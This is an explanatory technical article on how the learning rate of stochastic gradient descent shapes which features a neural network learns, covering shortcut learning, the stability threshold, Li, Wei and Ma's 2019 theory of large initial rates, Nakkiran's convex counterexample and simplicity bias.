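# How the learning rate of stochastic gradient descent decides which features a neural network learns

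## Learning rates, strong features and weak features

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns labels to photographs. It learns from photographs that people have already labelled, and it can use anything in them that tends to accompany a label as a cue for that label. In the usual example, most pictures of cows show them on grass, so a network can do well on the label "cow" by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of rule a shortcut. The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial classifier on photographs of cows. The classifier returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture, but for a cow on a beach its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

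A few photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also measured the effect on pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place and photograph every animal against the same scenery. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of animal pictures from the locations it had trained on and 41.04% of those from new locations. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error at new locations was still more than twice the error at the training locations, so the scenery around the animal can't be the whole explanation.

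A neural network can fit training pictures of cows on grass by using either the animal's shape or the grass. Which one it comes to rely on depends on the data and the network's design. Since 2019, researchers have added to these factors the learning rate, which sets how far the network's weights move at each training step. They ask whether a large learning rate leads the network to learn the shape when a small one would leave it relying on the grass.

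### The update and the loss

A network computes an output $f(x; w)$ from an input $x$ and a long list of adjustable numbers $w$, the weights. A loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the output misses the label $y$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small set of training examples, the batch, computes the gradient of the average loss on it (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the opposite way:

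$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla_w\, \ell\big(f(x_i; w_t),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $b$ is the number of examples in it, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, also called the step size. An epoch is one pass through the training set. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps. If the batch is the entire training set, the method is full-batch gradient descent, which involves no randomness. At the other extreme, *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) analyses batches of a single example, taken in the same order every epoch.

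The studies use two losses. One is squared loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(f - y)^2$, where $f$ is the network's output and $y$ is the label. One step on one example changes the weights $w$ by $\eta\,(y - f)\,\nabla_w f$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The residual, $y - f$, is positive when the output is too low and negative when it is too high. A step that is too long can carry the output past the label, which changes the residual's sign, so the next step pushes the output back.

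Cross-entropy works with probabilities. The network converts its outputs into a probability for each class, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With two classes, labels $y = \pm 1$ and a single output, this comes to $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$, and one step changes the weights by

$$\eta\,\frac{y}{1 + e^{yf}}\,\nabla_w f.$$

This factor shrinks as the output becomes more confidently right, but it never changes sign, so a single example has no target value for the output to overshoot. Oscillation under cross-entropy must come from examples whose gradients point in different directions, or from $f$ being nonlinear in the weights. The difference between the two losses matters here because Lu and colleagues prove their result for squared loss, whereas *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey,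 Prieto and colleagues, 2025) explains its experiments by a property of cross-entropy.

### What it means to learn a feature

Lu and colleagues replace photographs with an artificial data set in which "learning a feature" has an exact meaning. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has three patches, each a list of $d$ numbers. One patch always holds $y \cdot \mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is a fixed vector. With probability $1 - \rho$, another patch holds $y \cdot \mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed vector perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ and much longer. The remaining patches hold random noise. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is the strong feature, which represents the background, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the weak feature, which represents the object's shape. An input with both features is called a strong example, and an input with only $\mathbf{v}$ is called a weak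 example.

A network has learned $\mathbf{v}$ to the extent that its weights have grown along the direction of $\mathbf{v}$, that is, to the extent that the inner product $\langle w, \mathbf{v} \rangle$ exceeds the small random value it had before training. A linear model shows why length matters. Let $f = \langle w, x \rangle$ and take the strong example $x = y(\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v})$. One SGD step on squared loss adds $\eta\,(y - f)\,x$ to the weights, which raises the two inner products by

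$$\Delta \langle w, \mathbf{u} \rangle = \eta\,(1 - yf)\,\|\mathbf{u}\|^2, \qquad \Delta \langle w, \mathbf{v} \rangle = \eta\,(1 - yf)\,\|\mathbf{v}\|^2.$$

In their main simulation, Lu and colleagues give $\mathbf{u}$ length 2 and $\mathbf{v}$ length 0.4, so each step of the linear model advances the strong feature 25 times as far as the weak one. Their theorem assumes that $\mathbf{u}$ is at least 100 times as long as $\mathbf{v}$, which makes the factor at least 10,000.

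A feature can be strong because it is easy to fit, not only because of its length. In one of Barsbey and colleagues' data sets, the feature is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones is odd. Every bit has the same size, but a string with fewer bits is easier to learn.

Strong and weak describe how readily a network picks up a feature, while core and spurious describe whether the feature is reliable. Barsbey and colleagues split the input into a core feature and a spurious feature, $x = (x^c, x^s)$. The core feature has the same relation to the label in training and at test time, $p_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = p_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y)$. The spurious feature's relation to the label changes, $p_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y)$. A bias-conflicting example is a training example whose spurious feature points to the wrong label, such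 as a photograph of a cow on sand when most of the sand in the training set appears with camels.

SGD's preference for the dominant feature hurts when that feature is spurious, which is not always the case. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes handwritten digits with an added pixel that reveals the label only in training. If the pixel is dim, the digit is the dominant feature and SGD's preference helps, but if the pixel is bright, the preference hurts. How often the spurious feature agrees with the label also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a model learns the spurious feature faster at the start of training, $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label.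 At 95% agreement, a spurious feature 12% stronger than the core one meets the condition, but at 75% it has to be more than twice as strong.

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that developers call a feature spurious based on their own judgement of what is relevant to the task, for instance that the background has no bearing on what kind of bird a picture shows. The training data don't settle this. A network that uses grass and a network that uses shape can fit the same pictures equally well, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that both can also fit a test set drawn from the same source. Only test data that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish the two networks.

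### A missing cue and a misleading cue

Such test data come in two forms, and results on one do not apply to the other. In an absent-feature test, the strong feature is missing, as when the cow stands on a beach with no grass. In a conflicting-feature test, the strong feature is present but indicates the wrong label. Barsbey and colleagues use this second form of the cow example, in which the network mistakes a cow on sand for a camel because the camels in its training pictures stood in deserts.

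Suppose the output on an example with true label $y$ is $y\,a_v + s\,a_u$, where $a_v$ and $a_u$ are the positive contributions of the weak and the strong feature, and $s$ is the label the strong feature indicates, or 0 if that feature is missing. If $s = 0$, the network is right as long as $a_v$ is large enough to stand out from the noise. If $s = -y$, it is right only if $a_v > a_u$. A network that has learned both features, but the strong one better, is therefore right when the strong feature is missing and wrong when it conflicts with the label. The theorem of Lu and colleagues concerns test inputs without the strong feature, while the data sets of Barsbey and colleagues include conflicting examples, which are a harder test.

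Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran both tests on the same kind of photograph. They cut the main object out of pictures from nine classes and gave it a new background. Their network, trained on unaltered pictures, got 85.95% of unaltered test pictures right. Its accuracy was 63.23% on a black background and 48.77% on a background from one particular wrong class. Some of this loss comes from the editing itself, since accuracy fell to 73.80% even when the new background came from the right class. Compared with that figure, the misleading background lowered accuracy by 25 points and the missing one by about 11. The 11 points may overstate the effect of removing the background, because the network had never trained on objects against solid black.

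The figure was 53.58% when backgrounds were drawn at random from all nine classes. This test is unbiased because the background carries no information about the label, but it is close to a conflicting-feature test because about eight in nine backgrounds come from a wrong class. In an unbiased test with two classes, only half the examples conflict.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it can reveal a cue's effect only when the cue changes the final label. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, instead take the network's score for the class it predicts and subtract the score it gives the same image with the cue edited out. This measure can show that a network depends on a background even if the background never makes it answer incorrectly.

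### The stability threshold

The simplest loss on which to study the learning rate has one weight and constant curvature:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,(w - w^*)^2.$$

The minimum is at $w^*$, and $\lambda > 0$ is the second derivative, which measures how steeply the sides of the valley curve upwards. The gradient is $\lambda(w - w^*)$. Put this into the update and subtract $w^*$ from both sides:

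$$w_{t+1} - w^* = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,(w_t - w^*).$$

Every step multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The error dies away if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which for a positive learning rate means $\eta\lambda < 2$, or $\lambda < 2/\eta$. With $\lambda = 10$ the limit is $\eta = 0.2$. Starting from an error of 1:

| Learning rate $\eta$ | Factor $1 - 10\eta$ | Error at steps 0 to 4 | Error at step 10 |
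|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063 | 0.001 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, 0.063 | 0.001 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.331, 1.464 | 2.594 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. At 0.15, it crosses to the opposite side at every step but approaches the minimum just as fast, so a plot of the loss would look the same for both rates. At 0.21, each overshoot is 10% larger than the last.

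For a network with millions of weights, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, takes the place of $\lambda$. On a quadratic loss, the error along each eigenvector of the Hessian evolves separately, with the eigenvalue as its $\lambda$. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, reaches the limit first. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. At $\eta = 0.09$, each step multiplies the errors by $-0.8$ and $0.91$, so both shrink. At $\eta = 0.11$, the factors are $-1.2$ and $0.89$, so the weights diverge in the steep direction but still converge in the shallow one.

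In the linear model, the steep direction lies almost along the strong feature. In the proportions Lu and colleagues use in their simulation, the strong feature has length 2 and appears in 14 of 16 examples, while the weak feature has length 0.4 and appears in all 16. Without noise, the Hessian of the average squared loss then has eigenvalues of about 3.64 and 0.019 in the plane of the two features, and the eigenvector of the larger one points almost along $\mathbf{u}$. At $\eta = 0.5$ the factors are $-0.82$ and $0.99$, so the weights swing back and forth along the strong feature and hardly move in the other direction.

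### Why a network need not diverge

On a quadratic loss, crossing $2/\eta$ is fatal because the curvature is the same everywhere. A network's loss has different curvature at different weights, and an overshoot can end in a flatter place, from which the next step is shorter. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works this out exactly for the one-weight loss $\tfrac{1}{4}(x^2 - 1)^2$. Its curvature is $3x^2 - 1$, which equals 2 at the minimum $x = 1$, so the threshold there is $\eta = 1$. Just above it gradient descent neither converges nor diverges. It settles into a permanent alternation between two points,

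$$x_\pm = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{1 + 3/\eta} \pm \sqrt{1 - 1/\eta}\right).$$

At $\eta = 1.1$ these are 0.815 and 1.116. The curvature is 0.99 at the lower point and 2.74 at the upper one, on either side of $2/\eta = 1.82$. A small disturbance shrinks to 18% of its size with every round trip, so the alternation is stable, and it remains stable up to $\eta \approx 1.24$. Above that the pattern becomes more complicated and eventually chaotic, but it stays bounded up to $\eta = 2$, twice the threshold.

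Cohen and colleagues found that real networks, though far more complex than a single weight, also oscillate at the threshold under full-batch gradient descent, while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes a smooth path that predicts the time-averaged loss of oscillating gradient descent on several architectures, though less accurately as the learning rate grows.

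The threshold $2/\eta$ applies to full-batch gradient descent without additions such as momentum. Standard momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one, raises the threshold to $(2 + 2\beta)/\eta$, or $3.8/\eta$ for the common choice $\beta = 0.9$. With small batches, this correction also depends on the batch size, according to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026). For SGD, $2/\eta$ is therefore only an approximate guide to where instability begins.

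### Large compared with what

In all of these formulas, the learning rate $\eta$ is multiplied by a curvature $\lambda$. A learning rate is large when $\eta\lambda$ is near or above 2, so you can't tell whether it is large from $\eta$ alone. For example, removing the $\tfrac{1}{2}$ from the squared loss doubles every gradient, so $\eta = 0.05$ then has the same effect that $\eta = 0.1$ had before.

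Curvature also changes during training, often greatly. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network (an older convolutional design) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using steps too small for the threshold to affect training. The sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, which lowered the highest stable learning rate from about 0.32 to about 0.0009. A learning rate of 0.01 would be one thirtieth of the limit at the start and eleven times the limit when sharpness peaked.

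This is why a learning rate of 0.1 counts as small in some studies and large in others. In their simulations, Lu and colleagues use $\eta = 0.1$ as the small rate and 0.5 or 1.2 as the large one, and when they train an 18-layer ResNet, another convolutional network, they compare 0.01 with 0.75. Barsbey and colleagues plot training at a large rate of 0.1 and a small rate of 0.001. Xiao and colleagues started at 0.1 because it is a common setting for image classifiers, and their network still relied heavily on backgrounds. For a network with $m$ neurons per class and a strong feature $\mathbf{u}$, Lu and colleagues define a small rate as at most $m/(6\|\mathbf{u}\|^2)$ and a large rate as at least $m/(4\|\mathbf{u}\|^2)$, so doubling the length of the strong feature divides both limits by four.

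## The first account: a large initial learning rate changes the order of learning, 2019

By 2019 it was standard practice to start training an image classifier at a large learning rate and to lower, or anneal, the rate once accuracy stopped improving. Networks trained at a small rate throughout fitted their training data faster but usually did worse on new data. Li, Wei and Ma (2019) show this on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*. They trained a WideResNet16, a 16-layer convolutional network, for 200 epochs, once starting from a learning rate of 0.1 and once from 0.01, and divided the rate by five at epochs 60, 120 and 150. Until epoch 60 the small-rate network was more accurate on both the training images and the validation images, which were held back from training. The large-rate network overtook it after the first cut and finished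 at 90.41% validation accuracy, compared with 84.93% for the small-rate network.

Earlier explanations pointed to the sharpness of the minimum, the distance the weights travel from their starting point, or the amount of noise in SGD. None of these obviously explains why a network trained with a large initial rate performs worse than one trained with a small rate for the first 60 epochs and then better. Li and colleagues proposed that the two networks learn patterns in a different order. On their account, the small-rate network learns one kind of pattern so quickly that most of the training examples can no longer help it learn the other kind.

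### Two kinds of pattern

To prove that this can happen, they built an artificial data set. Each input has two halves, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, each a list of $d$ numbers, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first half can hold a linear pattern, $P$:

$$x_1 = \frac{y}{\sqrt d}\,w^* + n.$$

Here $w^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1, and $n$ is Gaussian noise with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate, restricted to draws whose component along $w^*$ has the same sign as the label. The sign of $\langle w^*, x_1 \rangle$ always gives the label, so a linear classifier with weights $w^*$ makes no mistakes. But $w^*$ is hard to find because the noise is much larger than the informative part of $x_1$. When $d = 10{,}000$, the informative part has a typical size of 0.02 and the noise has a length of about 1, so a network needs many examples to average out the noise.

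The second half can hold a memorisable pattern, $Q$. It points in one of only three directions:

$$x_2 = \alpha z \ \text{ if } y = +1, \qquad x_2 = \alpha(z \pm \zeta) \ \text{ if } y = -1.$$

The vector $z$ has length 1, $\zeta$ is perpendicular to $z$ and has the much smaller length $r = d^{-3/4}$ (0.001 for $d = 10{,}000$), and $\alpha$ is a random scale between 0 and 1. There is no other noise, so a few examples are enough to determine $Q$. But the positive direction $z$ lies exactly between the negative directions $z+\zeta$ and $z-\zeta$, so no linear classifier can separate them. Any linear function $g$ satisfies $g(z+\zeta) + g(z-\zeta) = 2g(z)$, so if $g$ is negative at $z+\zeta$ and $z-\zeta$, it is also negative at $z$.

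In their informal description, Li and colleagues put only the memorisable pattern in 20% of the examples, only the linear pattern in another 20%, and both in the remaining 60%. If an example lacks one of the patterns, the half of the input that would hold it is set to zero. Both patterns are reliable wherever they occur, so neither is spurious. Problems arise on test examples that lack the memorisable pattern.

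Li and colleagues call the linear pattern "easy to fit" because a simple classifier, such as a linear one, is enough to fit it, and they call the memorisable pattern "hard to fit". These terms are easy to confuse with the strong and weak features of Lu and colleagues, which differ in length. The two halves in Li and colleagues' setup have lengths of the same order, about 1 for $x_1$ and 0.5 on average for $x_2$. The terms also do not describe the order of learning. At a small learning rate, the network learns the "hard to fit" pattern first and comes to rely on it at the expense of the other, so this pattern corresponds to the strong feature.

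### What the small rate memorises

The network has two layers and $m$ hidden neurons. Each neuron takes the inner product of its input and its weights, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU function). Some neurons receive only $x_1$ and the others only $x_2$, so the network's output is a sum, $f(x) = f_P(x_1) + f_Q(x_2)$. Training changes the neurons' input weights but leaves their output weights at their random starting values. The loss is the two-class cross-entropy plus a small penalty on the size of the weights.

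At a small learning rate, $f_Q$ soon becomes accurate because every example of $Q$ repeats one of three directions, so the updates reinforce each other. In the proof, the bound on the number of steps needed to fit the examples that carry $Q$ grows as $d^{3/4}$, while the bound for those that carry only $P$ grows as $d$.

When an example contains both patterns, the cross-entropy factor $1/(1 + e^{yf})$ in its gradient falls from 0.5 at an output of zero to 0.0067 once $f_Q$ alone has brought $yf$ to 5. The example then hardly changes any weights, including those of $f_P$, which has learned almost nothing from it. Li and colleagues prove that the total change in $f_P$'s weights due to examples containing $Q$ stays negligible.

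The remaining examples carry only the linear pattern, and the formal theorem makes them scarce. It sets the number of training examples at $N = d/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is a small constant, and the share with only the linear pattern at $\kappa^2/2$, which gives $d/2$ such examples whatever $\kappa$ is. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, 5,000 of the million training examples carry only the linear pattern. If a fifth of the million carry only the memorisable pattern, 800,000 contain the linear one, but the small-rate network has to find a direction in 10,000 dimensions from just those 5,000. It can fit them perfectly by using their noise. The direction it finds is a combination of the examples it used, and its cosine with $w^*$ can't exceed 0.9, which leaves enough noise to misclassify a constant fraction of new examples that carry only the linear pattern.

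### Why gradient noise blocks the memorising

The analysis replaces the randomness of small batches with artificial noise. Each step uses the gradient of the full training loss $\hat L$ and adds a fresh Gaussian vector $\xi_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$ per weight:

$$U_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\mu)\,U_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla \hat L(U_t) + \xi_t\big).$$

$U_t$ holds the trained weights and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty on their size, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The noise pushes the weights around and the penalty pulls them back, so the random part of each weight settles at a variance $\tau^2$ that satisfies $(1-\eta\mu)^2\tau^2 + \eta^2\sigma^2 = \tau^2$. For small $\eta\mu$ this gives

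$$\tau^2 \approx \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\mu}.$$

The random part of the weights settles at a variance proportional to the learning rate. Li and colleagues draw the starting weights with the variance that matches the large rate, so training at that rate gradually replaces the random values without changing their overall size. At the small rate, most of the starting values remain after a comparable stretch of training.

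This matters for $Q$ because of the way relu neurons represent it. Each neuron has a boundary: it is active for inputs on one side and silent on the other. If $z-\zeta$, $z$ and $z+\zeta$ all fall on the same side, the neuron treats them linearly and can't help to separate them. Only a neuron whose boundary passes between them can, and since the directions lie close together, the share of such neurons is proportional to the tiny length $r$. Their joint contribution is the quantity

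$$D = f_Q(z+\zeta) + f_Q(z-\zeta) - 2f_Q(z),$$

which must fall well below zero before the network can classify $Q$.

At the small rate the boundaries hardly move, so neurons that start with a boundary in the gap keep it there, and their updates build up. At the large rate the noise keeps shifting the boundaries, so a neuron whose boundary is now in the gap had it outside for most of the earlier steps. There it received the same update as every other neuron on its side (up to a sign that cancels in the output). The neurons whose boundary now falls between $z$ and $z+\zeta$ have therefore received nearly the same updates as those whose boundary falls between $z$ and $z-\zeta$, and the two contributions to $D$ cancel almost completely. Li and colleagues prove that $|D|$ stays below about $r^2/\mu$, which is $d^{-1/4}$ for their choice of $\mu$ and vanishes as $d$ grows.

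The network can still learn the linear pattern despite the same noise. A single weight vector along $w^*$ classifies it correctly whichever neurons are active, so gradient descent has a fixed target even while the boundaries move. Because the output of $f_Q$ is not yet useful, the examples with both patterns keep their large gradients, and the network continues to learn $P$ from them.

### What annealing adds

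As long as $D$ is close to zero, the network can do no better than guess on the examples that carry only $Q$. Half of these have the direction $z$ and a quarter each have $z+\zeta$ and $z-\zeta$. Since cross-entropy is convex, the average loss on them can't fall much below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the loss when the output is zero. If these examples make up a fraction $q$ of the training set, the total training loss levels off near $q \log 2$, or 0.139 when $q = 0.2$. In this model, that is the plateau before the first cut in the learning rate, which comes when the loss is within a small margin $\varepsilon_1$ of that level.

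After the learning rate is cut from $\eta_1$ to a much smaller $\eta_2$, noise barely disturbs the weights. The share of neurons that switch between active and silent on a given input is at most of the order of $\sqrt{\eta_2/\eta_1}$. The boundaries are now stable enough for $f_Q$ to memorise its three directions, and for the same reason $f_P$ keeps what it has learned. Accuracy jumps because a class of examples becomes learnable all at once.

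The theorem compares the two schedules on new data. With $p \approx \kappa^2/2$ for the share of examples that carry only the linear pattern, and leaving out constant factors:

| Schedule | Test error |
|---|---|
| Large rate, then annealing | at most $p\,\kappa \log(1/\varepsilon_1)$ |
| Small rate throughout | at least $p$ |

The result depends on annealing as much as on the large rate. A network that kept the large rate for the whole period the proof covers would learn the linear pattern but would still do no better than chance on the examples with only $Q$. The large rate helps by delaying the learning of the memorisable pattern until the network has learned the linear one from all the examples that contain it.

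### A patch on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues then tested the idea on photographs. They added a memorisable pattern, a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, to the centre of CIFAR-10 images. They made each patch by adding a small class-specific offset to one shared random pattern, or subtracting it, so that the patches varied little but were hard to separate linearly. Of the 50,000 training images, 10,000 never had a patch. Each time one of the other 40,000 came up in training, the network received the patch alone with probability 0.2 and the photograph with the patch added with probability 0.8. Overall, 20% of the inputs were clean photographs, 16% were patches alone, and 64% were photographs with patches.

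The large-rate network trained at 0.1 for 30 epochs and at 0.004 for another 30. The small-rate network trained at 0.004 for all 60. A third network also trained at 0.004, but with Gaussian noise added to the input of every relu layer for the first 30 epochs and almost none afterwards. The small-rate network picked up the patch very quickly, while the other two learned it only after epoch 30. The final validation accuracies were:

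| Training | Images with patches mixed in | Unmodified images |
|---|---|---|
| Large rate, then annealing | 95.35% | 87.61% |
| Small rate | 92.83% | 69.89% |
| Small rate with noise | 94.43% | 81.36% |

The two learning rates differ by 2.5 points on images with patches and by almost 18 points on unmodified images. The second column is an absent-feature test. Li and colleagues report no conflicting-feature test, so these figures don't show whether a network would follow the patch or the photograph if the two indicated different classes.

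A large rate also does better on CIFAR-10 without any patches, which must account for part of the gap. Two further runs without patches help separate the effects. The small rate reached 83% and the large rate 90% when trained on all 50,000 photographs, and they reached 65% and 76% with only the 10,000 clean ones. The patches therefore lowered the small-rate network's accuracy by 13 points and the large-rate network's by about 2. This left the small-rate network much closer to its accuracy with 10,000 clean photographs than with 50,000, as we would expect if most of the patched photographs had taught it little about their contents.

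This is good evidence that the learning rate changes the order of learning, though the experiment was designed to bring out the effect. The researchers tuned the strength of the patch so that the networks trained at the two rates would not both ignore it or both overfit to it. The photographs also differ from the theorem's linear pattern, since no linear classifier does well on CIFAR-10. The experiment supports the competition for examples, but it gives less evidence about why a network can learn one of the patterns at the small rate and not at the large one.

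### How much depends on the noise

In the proof, only the noise $\xi_t$ moves the boundaries at the large rate, and this movement keeps the network from memorising $Q$. A referee in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2019) asked how important this noise was. Li and colleagues had shown that a small learning rate has the same guarantee if enough noise is added before the relu functions and later removed. In this account, then, the learning rate matters because it sets the amount of noise. Lu and colleagues' later argument from oscillation needs no added noise.

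In these experiments, noise explains much of the large rate's advantage, but perhaps not all of it. On ordinary CIFAR-10, noise raised the small-rate network from 84.93% to 89.65%, which closes 86% of the gap to the large rate, though this was a single run with a tuned noise level. With the patches, it closed 65% of the gap on unmodified images. Imperfect tuning could explain the rest, or long steps could have some effect that noise doesn't reproduce. The large-rate networks had only the randomness of small batches, which is neither Gaussian nor equal in all directions. Li and colleagues leave its analysis to future work.

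The theorem also depends on the scarcity of examples with only the linear pattern. Another NeurIPS referee pointed out that if there were more of them, the small-rate network could learn the pattern from those alone. With a million examples in 10,000 dimensions, the informal share of 20% would supply 200,000, which is enough to do so. Because these examples are just as rare in the test set, the guaranteed difference in overall error is small. With $\kappa = 0.1$ they make up 0.5% of the test set, so failing on all of them would add half a percentage point to the error. The guarantee is also purely asymptotic. For $\kappa = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$, the conditions on $\varepsilon_1$ can be met only if $d$ exceeds $10^{139}$. The proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but it can't be used to predict the size of the effect in a real network.

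Within weeks, *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) offered a different explanation of the same training schedule. It also holds that lowering the rate lets a network learn complex patterns, which fits the late learning of $Q$, but it attributes the benefit of the large initial rate to preventing the network from memorising noisy data. In the model of Li and colleagues, the large rate helps by preventing the network from learning the clean pattern too early.

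Li and colleagues also considered it crucial that a network's loss is non-convex. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, so the order in which training fits the patterns can't affect where it ends. Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, replied with an example that has two weights, no noise and a convex loss. Each input is one of two perpendicular unit vectors with equal probability, and the training set has three examples. With probability 3/4, one of the vectors appears twice and the other once. If $a$ and $b$ are the errors in the corresponding weights, the losses are

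$$L_{\text{train}} = \tfrac{2}{3}a^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}b^2, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2.$$

The training loss has curvature $4/3$ along $a$ and $2/3$ along $b$. At a very small learning rate, $a$ shrinks twice as fast as $b$, so when the training loss has fallen to some small value $\varepsilon$, almost all the remaining error is in $b$. Then $b^2 \approx 3\varepsilon$ and the test loss is about $1.5\varepsilon$. If training instead starts with $\eta = 1.5$, the stability threshold for the steeper direction, every step multiplies $a$ by $1 - 1.5 \cdot \tfrac{4}{3} = -1$, so its sign flips but its size stays the same. Meanwhile $b$ is multiplied by $1 - 1.5 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$ and becomes zero in one step. After the learning rate is annealed, $a$ shrinks until the training loss is $\varepsilon$. All the remaining error is now in $a$, with $a^2 = 1.5\varepsilon$,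 and the test loss is $0.75\varepsilon$, about half what it was with the small learning rate.

In Nakkiran's mechanism, the large rate changes the order of learning by overshooting in the steep direction, without noise. He considers the two mechanisms compatible and thinks that both may operate in real networks. However, his gives an advantage only if training stops early, because both schedules arrive at the same weights once the training loss reaches zero.

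## Why a strong feature stops a weak one from being learned, 2020 to 2022

Work by Nakkiran and by Li and colleagues showed how a large learning rate can change the order in which a network learns two patterns. A network that learns the strong feature first could still learn the weak one later, but the networks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) did not use the weak feature at all after training.

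### Digits joined to vehicles

Each of their images has a handwritten digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the other. One class pairs the digit zero with cars, and the other the digit one with trucks. The vehicles alone are nearly enough to tell the classes apart. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

Shah and colleagues trained four networks on 50,000 of the joined images, then shuffled either the vehicle halves or the digit halves among the test images. They measured how well the networks' scores still separated the classes using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one if the classes are equally common. Shuffling the vehicles left the area at 1.00 for all four networks, while shuffling the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.53. Accuracy with shuffled digits appears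 to be 49.3% to 50.1% for three of the networks, but the heading of the appendix table that gives these figures attributes them to shuffled vehicles, which contradicts the rest of the paper.

A network could have an accuracy of 50% even if it uses the vehicles. If it used both halves of the image but gave more weight to the digit, it would follow the shuffled digit and be wrong half the time. It would still score trucks above cars among images with the same digit, so the area would be about 0.8 in the ideal case. The measured areas make it unlikely that the networks used the vehicles in this way.

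Shah and colleagues stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01, which a network can achieve with the digits alone. The experiment therefore does not show whether the networks would have learned anything about the vehicles if training had gone on much longer.

In another experiment, ignoring the harder features lowered accuracy even on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. They made inputs of 50 numbers. The sign of one number gave the label in 90% of examples and was uninformative in the rest, so a classifier using it alone can't exceed 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 determined the label perfectly, but its values fell into seven bands that alternated between the classes, so the boundary needed six pieces. Networks trained on the banded numbers alone reached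 about 100% accuracy. Networks trained with the noisy number included reached only 94% to 95% on test data, and about 50% when the researchers shuffled that number across examples.

Shah and colleagues also looked for training settings that would avoid this. For each of six network sizes, they tried 180 combinations of settings, including constant learning rates from 0.001 to 0.3, and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. A network that had learned even one of the banded numbers would have had noticeably higher accuracy, but the selected networks still ignored all 49. This is some evidence that a larger learning rate doesn't always fix the problem. But they don't report the sharpness, so we can't tell how close these rates came to the stability threshold, and they caution that other variants of SGD might still work.

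The number of pieces does not always predict which feature a network will prefer. In Li and colleagues' data, the network trained with a small learning rate first learned the pattern that no linear classifier could separate, because noise obscured the linearly separable one. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier work had no general definition of a feature and offer one for networks with a single hidden layer.

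### How a fitted feature uses up the gradient

Shah and colleagues prove a version of their result for a small relu network and the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - yf)$, which has a constant slope until $yf$ reaches 1 and zero slope after that. The first input coordinate equals the label $y$. The second is 0 when $y = -1$ and randomly $+1$ or $-1$ when $y = +1$. The remaining coordinates are noise.

Every example pushes the weights on the first coordinate in a consistent direction, and after $t$ steps these weights bring $yf$ to about $\eta t/4$. On the second coordinate, the updates from $+1$ and $-1$ nearly cancel. After about $4/\eta$ steps, the network has fitted the examples using the first coordinate, while the weights on the second are still close to their tiny starting values. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps but leaves the outcome much the same.

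With cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks gradually. Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues then analysed features of unequal strength in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

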